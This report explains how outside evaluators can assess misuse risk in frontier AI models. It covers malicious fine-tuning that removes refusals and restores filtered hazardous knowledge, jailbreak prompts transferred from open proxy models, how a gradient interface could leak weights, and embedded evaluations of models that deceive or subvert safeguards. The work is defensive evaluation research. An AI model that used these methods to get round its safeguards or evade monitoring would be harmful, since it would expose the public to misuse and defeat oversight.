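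The strength of the attack made a large difference. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 training steps and made only 2% of the training examples harmful. A tuned version of a defence called Booster then cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, neither of the two defences in this experiment brought any model's harmfulness below 0.82. Booster might therefore be useful to a company that runs a fine-tuning service and can limit what its customers do, but those limits don't apply to someone who has stolen the weights.

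In a May 2026 study, Zloczower and colleagues varied only how long the attacker trained. They applied six defences to four open models and fine-tuned each on the same 9,000 harmful examples for three passes at each of three learning rates (how far each step moves the weights). In the 72 defended runs, harmfulness rose by an average of 0.37 on the same 0-to-1 scale. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

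Their explanation is that the defender has to move first. Some defences try to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour, and others try to make it lose its general ability if it does. In both cases the developer trains against only limited attacks, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack. An attacker who keeps training eventually changes the model more than the defence was trained to withstand.

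Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs, but this result is weaker than it sounds because the smallest increase was only 0.02. One defence, VAA, kept harmfulness on the model Zephyr below 0.07 throughout. But the defended model had lost much of its general ability before the attack, scoring 0.43 against 0.66 for the undefended version. Zloczower and colleagues ran each setting only once, and they point out that the attack was limited to three passes, so VAA might fail under a longer one.

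None of these attacks cost anywhere near a million dollars. For an attacker like the one in OpenAI's study, an evaluator should currently assume that refusal training will fail and base the result on what the model knows and can do. Durability figures are more useful when the attacker is weaker.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also filter hazardous material out of the training data, so that removing the model's refusals exposes much less of it. According to Tse and colleagues, models trained on filtered data resist malicious fine-tuning far better than models that developers patch afterwards, with no loss on unrelated tasks. In a 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

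OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of its training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues trained the model to stop refusing, and did the same with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose developers hadn't halved the biology data. They found no clear difference between the two models in biology.

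A filter that removes only half of the documents explaining a hazardous technique may leave plenty for a model to learn from. If there were 200 such documents, 100 would remain, whereas a filter that catches 99% would leave two. When a developer says it "filtered" its data, evaluators should ask what share of the hazardous material remained and how the developer measured it.

Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole scientific field, and less well when it targets narrow topics or attitudes such as willingness to refuse. It may be impractical for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when the prompt included a relevant textbook or paper.

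Fine-tuning can also restore the missing knowledge. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) examined models that work with proteins instead of ordinary text. Filtering reduced the targeted ability and mostly spared the others, but the reduction did not necessarily withstand fine-tuning. These models are smaller than frontier language models and therefore easier to retrain, so the result may not apply directly to frontier models.

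To test a claim about filtering, an evaluator should measure the model in three conditions: answering from memory, using relevant documents and web search, and after training on the kind of material the developer removed. The cost of that training is probably the best measure of what the filter achieved. If the model can relearn the material with $50 of computing and a public dataset, the filter barely slows someone who has stolen the weights.

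### What recent open-weight releases have published

Releasing a model's weights exposes it to the same attacks as having them stolen. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which first circulated in 2025, found that most technical reports on frontier open-weight models left out tests that assume attackers have the weights. It names gpt-oss as the only such model for which results of pre-release malicious fine-tuning are known to have been published.

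There is little sign that the large releases of autumn 2026 changed this. Amazon presented Ergo mainly through its benchmark scores, speed and cost. Mistral promoted its trillion-parameter Large 4 for coding and cybersecurity. Public results from malicious fine-tuning of either model are hard to find, though the companies may have run such tests without publishing them. Amazon has published safety evaluations of other models, such as *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026). Anyone judging either model should check its current model card and ask the developer.

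Mistral offered a hosted preview of Large 4 on 6 October and released the weights at the end of the month. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that three weeks of extra training between the two releases raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence. An evaluator who had tested only the preview would have tested a weaker model than the one anyone can now download.

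A preview can still be useful if the developer spends the time testing. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first gave its model GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then widened access through its own servers, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Under their framework, worst-case testing with malicious fine-tuning is necessary before an open release. Since Z.AI co-wrote the framework, outsiders can reasonably ask it for results from such tests.

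### Evaluating the risk without the weights

An evaluator who can't retrain a closed model should first ask for a helpful-only version and give it good tools. If that version scores above the failure line, the evaluator doesn't need to fine-tune it. A score below the line is less conclusive, since training on the dangerous domain might raise it.

In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding web browsing, and their extra training in hacking added almost nothing. For a model that has already had extensive reinforcement learning, a helpful-only version with tools may come fairly close to what a retrained one can do. This evidence comes from a single model, though, and better training data might have produced a larger gain.

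The evaluator can also specify a fine-tuning run for the developer to carry out. METR's review shows that an outsider can improve a test this way without access to the weights. OpenAI sent METR a draft of the study, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a retrained o4-mini. METR made 17 recommendations. In response to one, OpenAI added the protocols with deliberate errors to the training data, which made the final test harder to pass than the one originally planned. OpenAI counted nine recommendations as adopted, and its model card also lists the ones it rejected.

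The review had limits. Recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days, METR didn't consider whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. OpenAI asked METR only to remove a reference to an earlier draft, and METR says its conclusions stayed the same.

The evaluator's specification should fix the checkpoint, the training examples, the failure score, the computing budget and the tools. The developer should return the results of every run, including those that went badly, and enough transcripts to show whether the model failed because it lacked the ability or because something in the run broke.

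If the developer refuses both requests, the evaluator should report the risk as unassessed. A sentence such as "We did not test what this model could do after malicious fine-tuning, and our results do not apply to anyone who holds its weights" is enough. It should appear beside the main result so that readers who see a low jailbreak rate also see this limitation.

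## Arranging deeper access, and what laboratories now grant

An evaluator who specifies a fine-tuning run for the developer to carry out does not work with the model directly. Other arrangements let outsiders do more of the work themselves, including gradient-based searches, while the weights stay on the developer's machines.

| Arrangement | Main cost | What could leak | What the evaluator has to trust |
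|---|---|---|---|
| Interface that returns chosen internals | Building and maintaining the interface | Parts of the weights, a little with each answer | That the numbers come from the right model |
| Evaluator's code, run by the developer | Engineers' time; slow debugging | Little about the model, but possibly the evaluator's test questions | That the developer ran the code unchanged and returned every result |
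| Work on the developer's premises | Staff, screening and secure equipment | Whatever people remember or carry out | That the developer showed them the relevant systems |
| Secure enclave | Special hardware; harder computation | Little, unless someone defeats the hardware | The chip's maker, and the code both sides approved |

### Computing gradients on someone else's machines

With an interface, the evaluator sends a prompt and receives agreed internal values, such as the gradients that a search uses to shortlist tokens. Charnock and colleagues favour this kind of structured access because evaluators can use some grey-box and white-box methods without holding the weights. But the returned values still contain information about the weights. Even log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and some details of its architecture.

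Gradients can give away much more. In the last layer of a typical language model, the logit for token $i$ is $z_i = w_i \cdot h$, where $h$ is the final activation and $w_i$ is that token's row of weights. The slope of the logit with respect to the activation is

$$\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial h} = w_i$$

so this gradient simply is a row of the weights. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, someone who could request it for every token would copy the whole layer in 100,000 requests. A safer interface would return slopes only for the input tokens, and only for scores that both sides had agreed on.

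The interface could also return less data. For an attack string of 20 tokens, each step of the search uses a gradient value for each of 100,000 possible tokens at every position, which is 2 million numbers, or about 4 megabytes at two bytes each. If the interface returned only the identities of the 256 most promising tokens at each position, each response would be about 20 kilobytes. A search of 500 steps would then export 10 megabytes instead of 2 gigabytes. The search would lose little, because it uses the gradient only to make a shortlist.

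The evaluator can check whether the gradients are genuine if the interface accepts small changes to the embeddings. Let $e$ be the embeddings, $g$ the gradient that came back, $d$ a direction the evaluator picks at random and $\eta$ a small step. Then

$$\frac{L(e+\eta d)-L(e)}{\eta} \approx g \cdot d$$

If $g \cdot d$ is −0.3, a step of 0.01 along $d$ should lower the loss by about 0.003. Repeating this check in many directions would expose invented gradients, but it would not show that customers use the same model.

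Alternatively, the evaluator can write the search program and have the developer run it. The output can be a short list of attack strings and success rates, so very little information about the weights has to leave the developer. The developer must check the program for hidden ways of extracting data, and every bug requires another exchange of messages. To check the developer's work, the evaluator can ask the developer to run the program on an open-weight model too, and compare the result with their own. A match shows that the developer can run the program properly, but not that it did so on the target model.

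On-site work removes much of this delay. Evaluators run their own tests on the developer's computers, and the developer can stop files from leaving. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that this allows deeper access under stronger security controls. On-site work also takes up the developer's staff time, and evaluators may never learn about systems they aren't shown.

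A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor whose memory even the machine's owner can't normally read. The developer loads the weights, the evaluator loads the test, and the hardware signs a record of the code that ran. Only results that both sides approved in advance leave the enclave. In principle, this protects both the model and the test questions, and the evaluator doesn't have to take the developer's word for which program ran. But both parties have to be online at the same time, and Charnock and colleagues think such tools probably need to become more efficient before developers can use them reliably on large models. An evaluator planning a gradient search this year will more likely have to run it on site or send the developer code to run.

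### What could leak, and from whom

Developers usually cite security when they refuse deeper access. The most detailed public attempt to assess the risks is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Drawing on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, it rates how much each type of access could contribute to threats such as model theft. The table gives some of the ratings.

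| Access | Model theft | Jailbreak | Altering the model | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Medium | High | Not applicable | Low | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | Not applicable | High | Not applicable |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

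A "high" rating means that the access is a main route to the harm and that an attack would be much harder without it. The rating doesn't estimate how likely an evaluator is to cause the harm. Queries get a high rating for jailbreaks because people jailbreak a model by querying it, which is also what the evaluator is there to do.

The matrix is less helpful for gradients, which have no separate row. Hurel and colleagues put reading activations and reading weights in the same row, so that row's "high" rating for model theft covers everything from reading one activation to copying the full set of weights. A developer who cited that rating to refuse a narrow gradient interface would be applying a judgment about downloading the weights. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and open to revision. Google, which develops frontier models, supported the project.

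They mostly recommend ordinary security measures: credentials that expire automatically, logged sessions, environments that block exports, isolated fine-tuning, and a duty to report breaches. They assign every technical control to the developer and nearly all the procedural and contractual ones to both sides. Evaluators also need their own security. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in 2026 and later probed its public infrastructure, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. The stolen key was for public models, and a key to a helpful-only model could have been much more useful to an attacker.

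The evaluator also has secrets to protect, because a test loses its value once the developer has trained the model on its questions. A developer could do this in good faith, since transcripts of failed tests are natural material for safety training. Some questions about weapons would also help an attacker who stole the test.

An evaluator can ask the developer not to store the prompts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such "zero-data retention" for outside testers where needed. The evaluator can also split the questions at random and withhold half from the developer until the final test. Suppose the finished model gives harmful answers to 6 of the 300 questions the developer has seen and to 36 of the 300 it hasn't. Chance would almost never produce so large a gap, so the evaluator should rely on the 12% rate from the unseen questions rather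 than the 2%.

Enclaves could make this precaution unnecessary, but it may matter more when evaluators are embedded with the developer. An evaluator who runs private tests on a developer's laptop gives the developer a chance to copy them, unless the agreement specifies who may read the logs.

### Checking that the tested model is the one served

An evaluation is of little use to the people who rely on it if it tests the wrong model. In September 2025, for example, Apollo Research tested a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that may differ from the version customers get. A developer can also change a hosted service without changing the weights, by editing the system prompt, adjusting a classifier or routing some requests to another model. The evaluation report should therefore identify the model version, system prompt, classifiers and routing, and the agreement should require the developer to announce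 later changes.

The simplest check on the weights is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file. Changing a single weight would change the string. The developer can record the hash of the tested checkpoint, and an evaluator on site can compute the hash of the file on the production servers. Matching hashes show that the files are the same, but not which file the developer uses to answer a particular customer. Developers also often compress weights before serving them, which changes the hash even if the model behaves almost identically.

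Without seeing any files, evaluators can compare behaviour by sending the same prompts through the test interface and an ordinary customer account, preferably one the developer can't recognise. If the test interface refuses 100 of 1,000 prompts and the customer account refuses 140, the difference is four percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 to 6.8. The two services differ in some way, but the evaluator can't tell from refusal rates alone whether the cause is the model or a filter. Equal refusal rates would be much weaker evidence, because two different models can refuse equally often. If both services return token probabilities, the evaluator can compare those instead, since the same weights should give nearly the same probabilities for the same text.

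A newer method could prove that the model under test is the one the public service runs. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system in which the provider first commits to a model, in effect fixing a fingerprint of it, and then proves that this model produced a given response. It uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that someone performed a computation correctly, which can keep some inputs secret. Here, the secret input could be the weights. The evaluator would check that the model under test and the public service use the same commitment.

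FlashProve is a prototype, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the overhead of its proofs as 70 to 95 times. If that refers to computing time, an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take roughly 12 to 16 minutes.

But the evaluator wouldn't need a proof for every answer. If the provider swaps in another model for 5% of answers, requiring proofs for 60 answers picked at random afterwards gives about a 95% chance of catching at least one swap, by the rule of three. At the higher overhead, 60 proofs would take about as much computation as 5,700 ordinary answers, which is feasible for a large evaluation. The provider would have to record what it did for every answer before learning which ones to prove.

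Even a perfect proof of this kind covers only the model, so the evaluator still has to check the classifiers and the system prompt separately. Proof that customers are using the committed model is also no evidence that the model is safe.

### What developers report about outside tests

Developers usually describe outside testing in a model's system card, the report they publish with a release. OpenAI's 2025 account of its practice describes three kinds of outside work. Some organisations run their own tests, others review OpenAI's methods, and specialists try the model on tasks from their own fields and judge how much it would help a novice.

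By default, OpenAI gives testers models that are ready, or nearly ready, for the public. For GPT-5, released in August 2025 and long superseded, it also let outside groups test early checkpoints. Those working on biology and hacking had versions with and without safeguards, and several groups could read the model's reasoning directly. OpenAI doesn't describe giving any of them activations or gradients.

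The table puts this beside later practice, including some cases from earlier sections.

| Model | Outside testers | Time | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Several, including Apollo Research, which ran 26 evaluations | Not stated | Early checkpoints; reduced safeguards or raw reasoning for some |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research and the UK's AISI | Less than a week | A snapshot, for Apollo Research |
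| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio and AISI | 2 to 9 April for SecureBio; six hours of expert work for AISI's jailbreak | Two pre-release versions for SecureBio; AISI could not properly test the final configuration |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026 | Several | Not stated | With harmlessness training, without it, or both |

Google also uses outside evaluations in its risk assessments, according to Charnock and colleagues, but comparable details for recent Gemini models are hard to find. Readers of a Gemini model card should look for the testers' names, the test dates and the exact model version, and treat anything missing as unknown.

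Developers run white-box tests themselves. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to estimate the worst case, and Anthropic suppressed Mythos Preview's recognition of tests by changing its activations. Neither experiment used gradients to search for attack prompts, which is the test an evaluator would most want if the attacker holds a closely related model. OpenAI said it asked outsiders to review the gpt-oss work rather than repeat it because few organisations outside the major laboratories have the necessary infrastructure and expertise. That is a fair reason for the developer to do the training, but not for denying evaluators access to the resulting model.

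Government institutes have tested more widely. AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested models before release and set up voluntary agreements with developers. In 2025 the US government shifted the centre's focus towards national security, including possible backdoors in adversaries' AI systems. None of this shows whether either institute had gradients for a closed model, and under voluntary agreements the developer decides whether to provide them.

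Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 also required testers to get its written approval before publishing, and made the contract's terms confidential. If a report contained no criticism, readers couldn't know whether the testers had found nothing to criticize or OpenAI had withheld approval. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that no payment depended on a test's results.

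### Evaluators inside the companies

Since autumn 2026, some developers have hosted embedded evaluators, who have access to certain internal systems and staff. Apollo Research argues that tests of a final checkpoint couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. Outsiders with only a chat interface also can't check whether a company's monitoring covers every internal use of a model.

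METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the broadest that either company has announced. Six METR staff have Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require redactions. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

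OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares them with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and developer | Subject | Duration | Access described | Weights, gradients or fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments | Undisclosed | Internal tools and systems | Undisclosed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Four months, with a team of six | Selected models, training checkpoints and data; monitoring records; researchers | Undisclosed |
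| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study of monitoring | Undisclosed | Samples from checkpoints, transcripts, monitoring records | Undisclosed; sampling requires none of them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, raw reasoning, internal tests, transcripts, safety case documents | Not in the published terms |
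| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Undisclosed | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform | Some internals; gradients, weights and fine-tuning undisclosed |

OpenAI's four agreements concern models that deceive or misbehave and the systems meant to catch them, rather than attackers. That work is important, but it won't show an evaluator what a thief could do with OpenAI's weights. Goodfire's researchers may well work with gradients, since many tools for studying a model's internals use them, but their main task is to help OpenAI's researchers improve training. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

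#### What they may publish

METR's first reports after the Anthropic announcement show how redaction works in practice. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely give its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help rival companies develop AI faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

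Readers of that assessment have to rely heavily on METR's judgment, but there is some evidence that METR was free to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had read a private version of the report, so it could check Anthropic's reasoning against material the public never saw.

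OpenAI's new terms are better for evaluators than those in its 2025 contract excerpts. All four assessors can publish, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the fullest terms. Transluce has editorial control of its report, takes no payment, and will disclose which requests for further access OpenAI granted or refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted findings, and Transluce can also take disputes to the committee.

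If Transluce found a serious fault in an internal model and none in the released ones, the committee would know about it, but the public report would cover only the released models. Readers therefore shouldn't treat that report as an assessment of every model OpenAI runs.

Apollo Research will publish two reports, one on whether training encourages subversion and another on testing, internal use and detection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it can't do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain its working conditions as essential.

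Requests for delay are sometimes reasonable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessments include time to fix problems before publication. If the finding is a jailbreak of a hosted model, a few weeks' delay keeps a working method from attackers while the developer fixes the flaw. The case for delay is weaker when the flaw is in weights that have already leaked, because the developer can't fix those copies. The agreement should therefore set a maximum delay for each kind of finding.

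#### Objections to OpenAI's programme

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce writes that its pilot isn't comparable to such access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who object to the projects' narrow scope. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

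OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and OpenAI has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Both sides can be right, because evaluators can have deep access for one question and none for another. Access to raw reasoning and training checkpoints is more than most outside testers had in 2025. But employees who can speak to evaluators only through the company are less likely to tell them about problems it would prefer to keep quiet, and evaluators can't request documents they don't know exist. A practical remedy would be to give employees a confidential channel to the evaluators and have OpenAI review only what the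 evaluators want to publish.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend more than these pilots provide, including continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter, and the same access as the developer's own staff who do similar work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluations may achieve little if companies ignore the findings when they make decisions. Evaluators stand to gain from more access and funding, and the same few researchers appear on several of these papers. Equal access is still a useful test of an agreement, because anyone can ask what the company's own risk team can do that the outsiders can't. When attackers may hold gradients, the relevant comparison is with the team that fine-tunes models to measure the worst case.

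Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes, citing TechCrunch. A team with full gradient access but no tested search method could easily learn less than an experienced team with only query access.

### The European code and the White House Accord

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving independent evaluators sufficient access, information, time and resources. Hurel and colleagues note that this access can include internal components of the model and versions without safeguards "where appropriate".

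What counts as appropriate is less clear. According to Charnock and colleagues, the code allows three standards, which they match to their own levels:

| Standard in the code | Their level | Model access in brief |
|---|---|---|
| "Best practice" | AL1 | Black-box |
| "The state of the art" | AL2 | Grey-box, with some fine-tuning |
| "More innovative" processes | AL3 | White-box, with gradients |

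If this reading is right, a developer can meet the code's minimum without letting any outsider compute a gradient. An evaluator could still argue that internal access is appropriate for a particular model, for example because the developer admits it can't stop a capable state from stealing the weights. That argument would be strongest if the evaluator named the gradient search or fine-tuning run it wanted to do and explained why the same question couldn't be answered with AL1 access.

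Agreements should list every signal the evaluator will receive, not just an access level, because published definitions of the levels differ. Hurel and colleagues at RUSI borrow AL1 to AL3 from Charnock and colleagues but move some items between them. Raw reasoning and system prompts are in AL1 in the original scheme but in AL2 in RUSI's version. An evaluator promised "AL1 access" could therefore get much less than expected.

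Real agreements also mix the levels. Transluce's published terms describe roughly AL1 access to the models, since they include raw reasoning but no activations, gradients or fine-tuning. But the internal tests, transcripts and safety case documents go well beyond the information AL1 requires, and six weeks is longer than its minimum of 20 business days. SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 was too short for AL1, whatever access SecureBio had.

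The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Anthropic says the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. More recently, the Accord has also added a deadline. OpenAI presents its four agreements as meeting its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, although he thinks the agreements break Altman's stronger promise.

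On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The audits may bring outside scrutiny to companies that have published little about such scrutiny. But an auditor can check internal controls by reading documents and interviewing staff, without querying a model. Unless the new standards cover access to models, a company could keep its promise under the Accord while every outside evaluator still worked without gradients.

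## Combining the results into a verdict: a worked case

An evaluator without gradients usually gets several results that seem to disagree. The following case takes one evaluation from plan to report. The model, Heron, and all the numbers about it are invented.

Heron is a closed model that its developer serves behind input and output classifiers. The developer has trained it to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology. Customers get only text, with no token probabilities or fine-tuning. The evaluator has ten working days, may send 100 harmful queries a day, and gets no gradients.

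Apollo Research suggests building embedded evaluations around the developer's own safety claims, which the evaluators then try to verify or falsify. This works for outside tests too. Heron's developer makes three claims, and the evaluator writes down in advance what would refute each one:

1. Ordinary harmful requests succeed less than 1% of the time. A failure rate clearly above 1% would refute this.
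2. Attack prompts developed on open-weight models don't work on the service. One genuine success would refute this.
3. The hazardous knowledge is gone from the weights. A score above 50% on a biology test after fine-tuning would refute this.

### Three results

For the first claim, specialists write 600 harmful requests independently of one another, and Heron gives harmful help on none of them. The failure rate for such requests is therefore at most about 0.5% per query, with 95% confidence. At that upper limit, an attacker who made 2,000 similar attempts could still expect 10 successes.

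For the second, the evaluator takes 200 new requests and sends each one twice, once plainly and once with an attack prompt found on open proxy models. Specialists grade the answers and count only correct, useful help as a success. Six of the 200 attacks succeed, a rate of 3% with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 6%. None of the plain requests succeed. If the attack prompts made no difference, the chance that all six successes came from them would be 1 in 64.

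These tests use up all 1,000 queries. For the third claim, the developer runs a fine-tuning test to the evaluator's specification. Heron scores 29% before fine-tuning and 65% after it on a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%. A reference version without the suppression scores 71%, so fine-tuning restored 36 of the 42 suppressed points, or 86%. The same training adds only three points to a similar model that never saw the hazardous material, which suggests that fine-tuning mostly uncovered knowledge Heron already had.

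### A verdict for each attacker

| Attacker | Claim | Verdict | Basis and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user who sends plain requests | Fewer than 1% succeed | Supported | No failures in 600 queries; covers only requests like those tested |
| User with attack prompts from open models | The prompts don't work | Refuted | 6 of 200 worked; 3% is a minimum, because proxies miss weaknesses |
| Skilled user who adapts prompts for weeks | The service holds out | Not assessed | No expert red-team campaign |
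| Customer with token probabilities or fine-tuning | None made | Not assessed | Heron offers neither feature |
| Holder of a distilled copy, using the copy itself | None made | Not assessed | No copy to test |
| Insider | Access controls prevent misuse | Not assessed | The developer didn't answer questions about access |
| Thief with the full weights | The hazardous knowledge is gone | Refuted | 65% after fine-tuning, above the 50% line |

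The verdict can depend on how the claim is worded. If the developer had claimed that fewer than 5% of transferred attacks work, the evaluator could neither support nor refute that claim, because the interval runs from 1% to 6%. The report should call the claim undecided and estimate how much more testing would settle it. At the same 3% success rate, about 500 requests would bring the top of the interval just below 5%.

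The first two verdicts are also less separate than they look, because once somebody posts a working attack prompt on a forum, an ordinary user can paste it in. The evidence for the first claim comes from people who ask plainly, so it is little evidence of what the same people could get from the model after that.

The last verdict refutes only the claim that the knowledge is gone. It doesn't show that a stolen Heron would be dangerous, because how much a thief would gain depends on what the best open-weight models can already do, and this evaluator didn't test any of them.

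### Why the results have no average

The three headline figures average about 30%, but that average is not the rate of anything because each figure is a share of something different. The 0% is a share of queries, the 3% is a share of requests under attack, and the 86% is a share of recovered test points.

Pooling only the two sets of queries is worse, though it looks more respectable. Six failures in 800 queries is 0.75%, which is below the developer's 1% line, so the service would appear to pass. The evaluator could lower the pooled rate to about 0.1% by sending another 5,400 plain requests, if none produced a failure, but the six attack prompts would still work as well as before.

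Attackers choose their method, so an average that includes plain requests understates the success rate of someone who has a working prompt. A single figure makes sense only if it weights each attacker by how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage follows. None of Heron's tests measured how often attackers try or how much damage follows.

### From red-team effort to expected harm

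*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows what such a calculation would need. The paper, which has three authors from the UK's AI Security Institute, considers a hosted assistant that could help a novice (someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) cause large-scale harm.

Specialists write a representative set of harmful requests. Each member of a red team then tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent getting round the safeguards. Banning the testers would interrupt the test, so the developer instead tells them when they would have lost their account and adds time to their recorded hours. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

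The developer puts the resulting curve into a model of harm. If would-be attackers make $a$ serious attempts a year, each success does damage $D$, $f(t)$ describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and $p(t)$ is the chance of success after time $t$, the expected harm per year is

$$R = a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Safeguards lower $R$ by making everything take longer, so more people give up. The key number is the difference between $R$ with the safeguarded assistant and $R$ with no assistant.

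Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, and anyone who completes the work has a 10% chance of success. (These figures are invented too.)

| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist that long | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 100 | 2.5% | 0.05 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 50% | 1 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 80 | 5% | 0.1 |

The safeguarded assistant adds 0.05 successes a year, or one every twenty years. If each success did a billion dollars of damage, the added damage would average $50 million a year, which the developer could compare with a threshold set in advance.

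Now suppose that someone publishes a universal jailbreak that cuts the 60 days of evasion to one. The work then takes 21 days, nearly half of the attackers persist, and the assistant adds almost 0.95 successes a year, about nineteen times as many as before. Heron's six successes therefore matter more than one would think from the 3% figure. The evaluator should check whether they came from six different attack prompts or from one. If one prompt produced all six, it may work on many other requests, and the evaluator should use the next queries to find out whether it does.

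Clymer and colleagues plan for sudden failures of this kind. Red-teaming continues after release, and the developer commits to fixing problems or restricting access within a month. In their example simulation, risk takes three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appears, so a one-month response is fast enough. They call the one-month figure arbitrary and acknowledge that the approach is hard to justify where a few requests could do serious damage.

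Heron's evaluator doesn't have the data to fill in this model. Counting failures per query doesn't show how many hours a determined novice would need, and the transfer test gives at most one point on the curve (say, 60 hours of work for six answers). Even a full curve would leave a lot to judgement. Clymer and colleagues describe theirs as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that red teams can measure how hard a dangerous capability is to reach, but relating this to overall risk needs more research. The report on Heron should therefore list expected harm as not assessed and recommend that the next round record hours as well as successes.

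### What the failed fine-tuning test means for the service

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* distinguishes two kinds of safety case against misuse. The first is an argument that the model lacks the dangerous capability. The second is an argument, based on red-teaming, that the safeguards keep attackers from accessing the capability even though the model has it.

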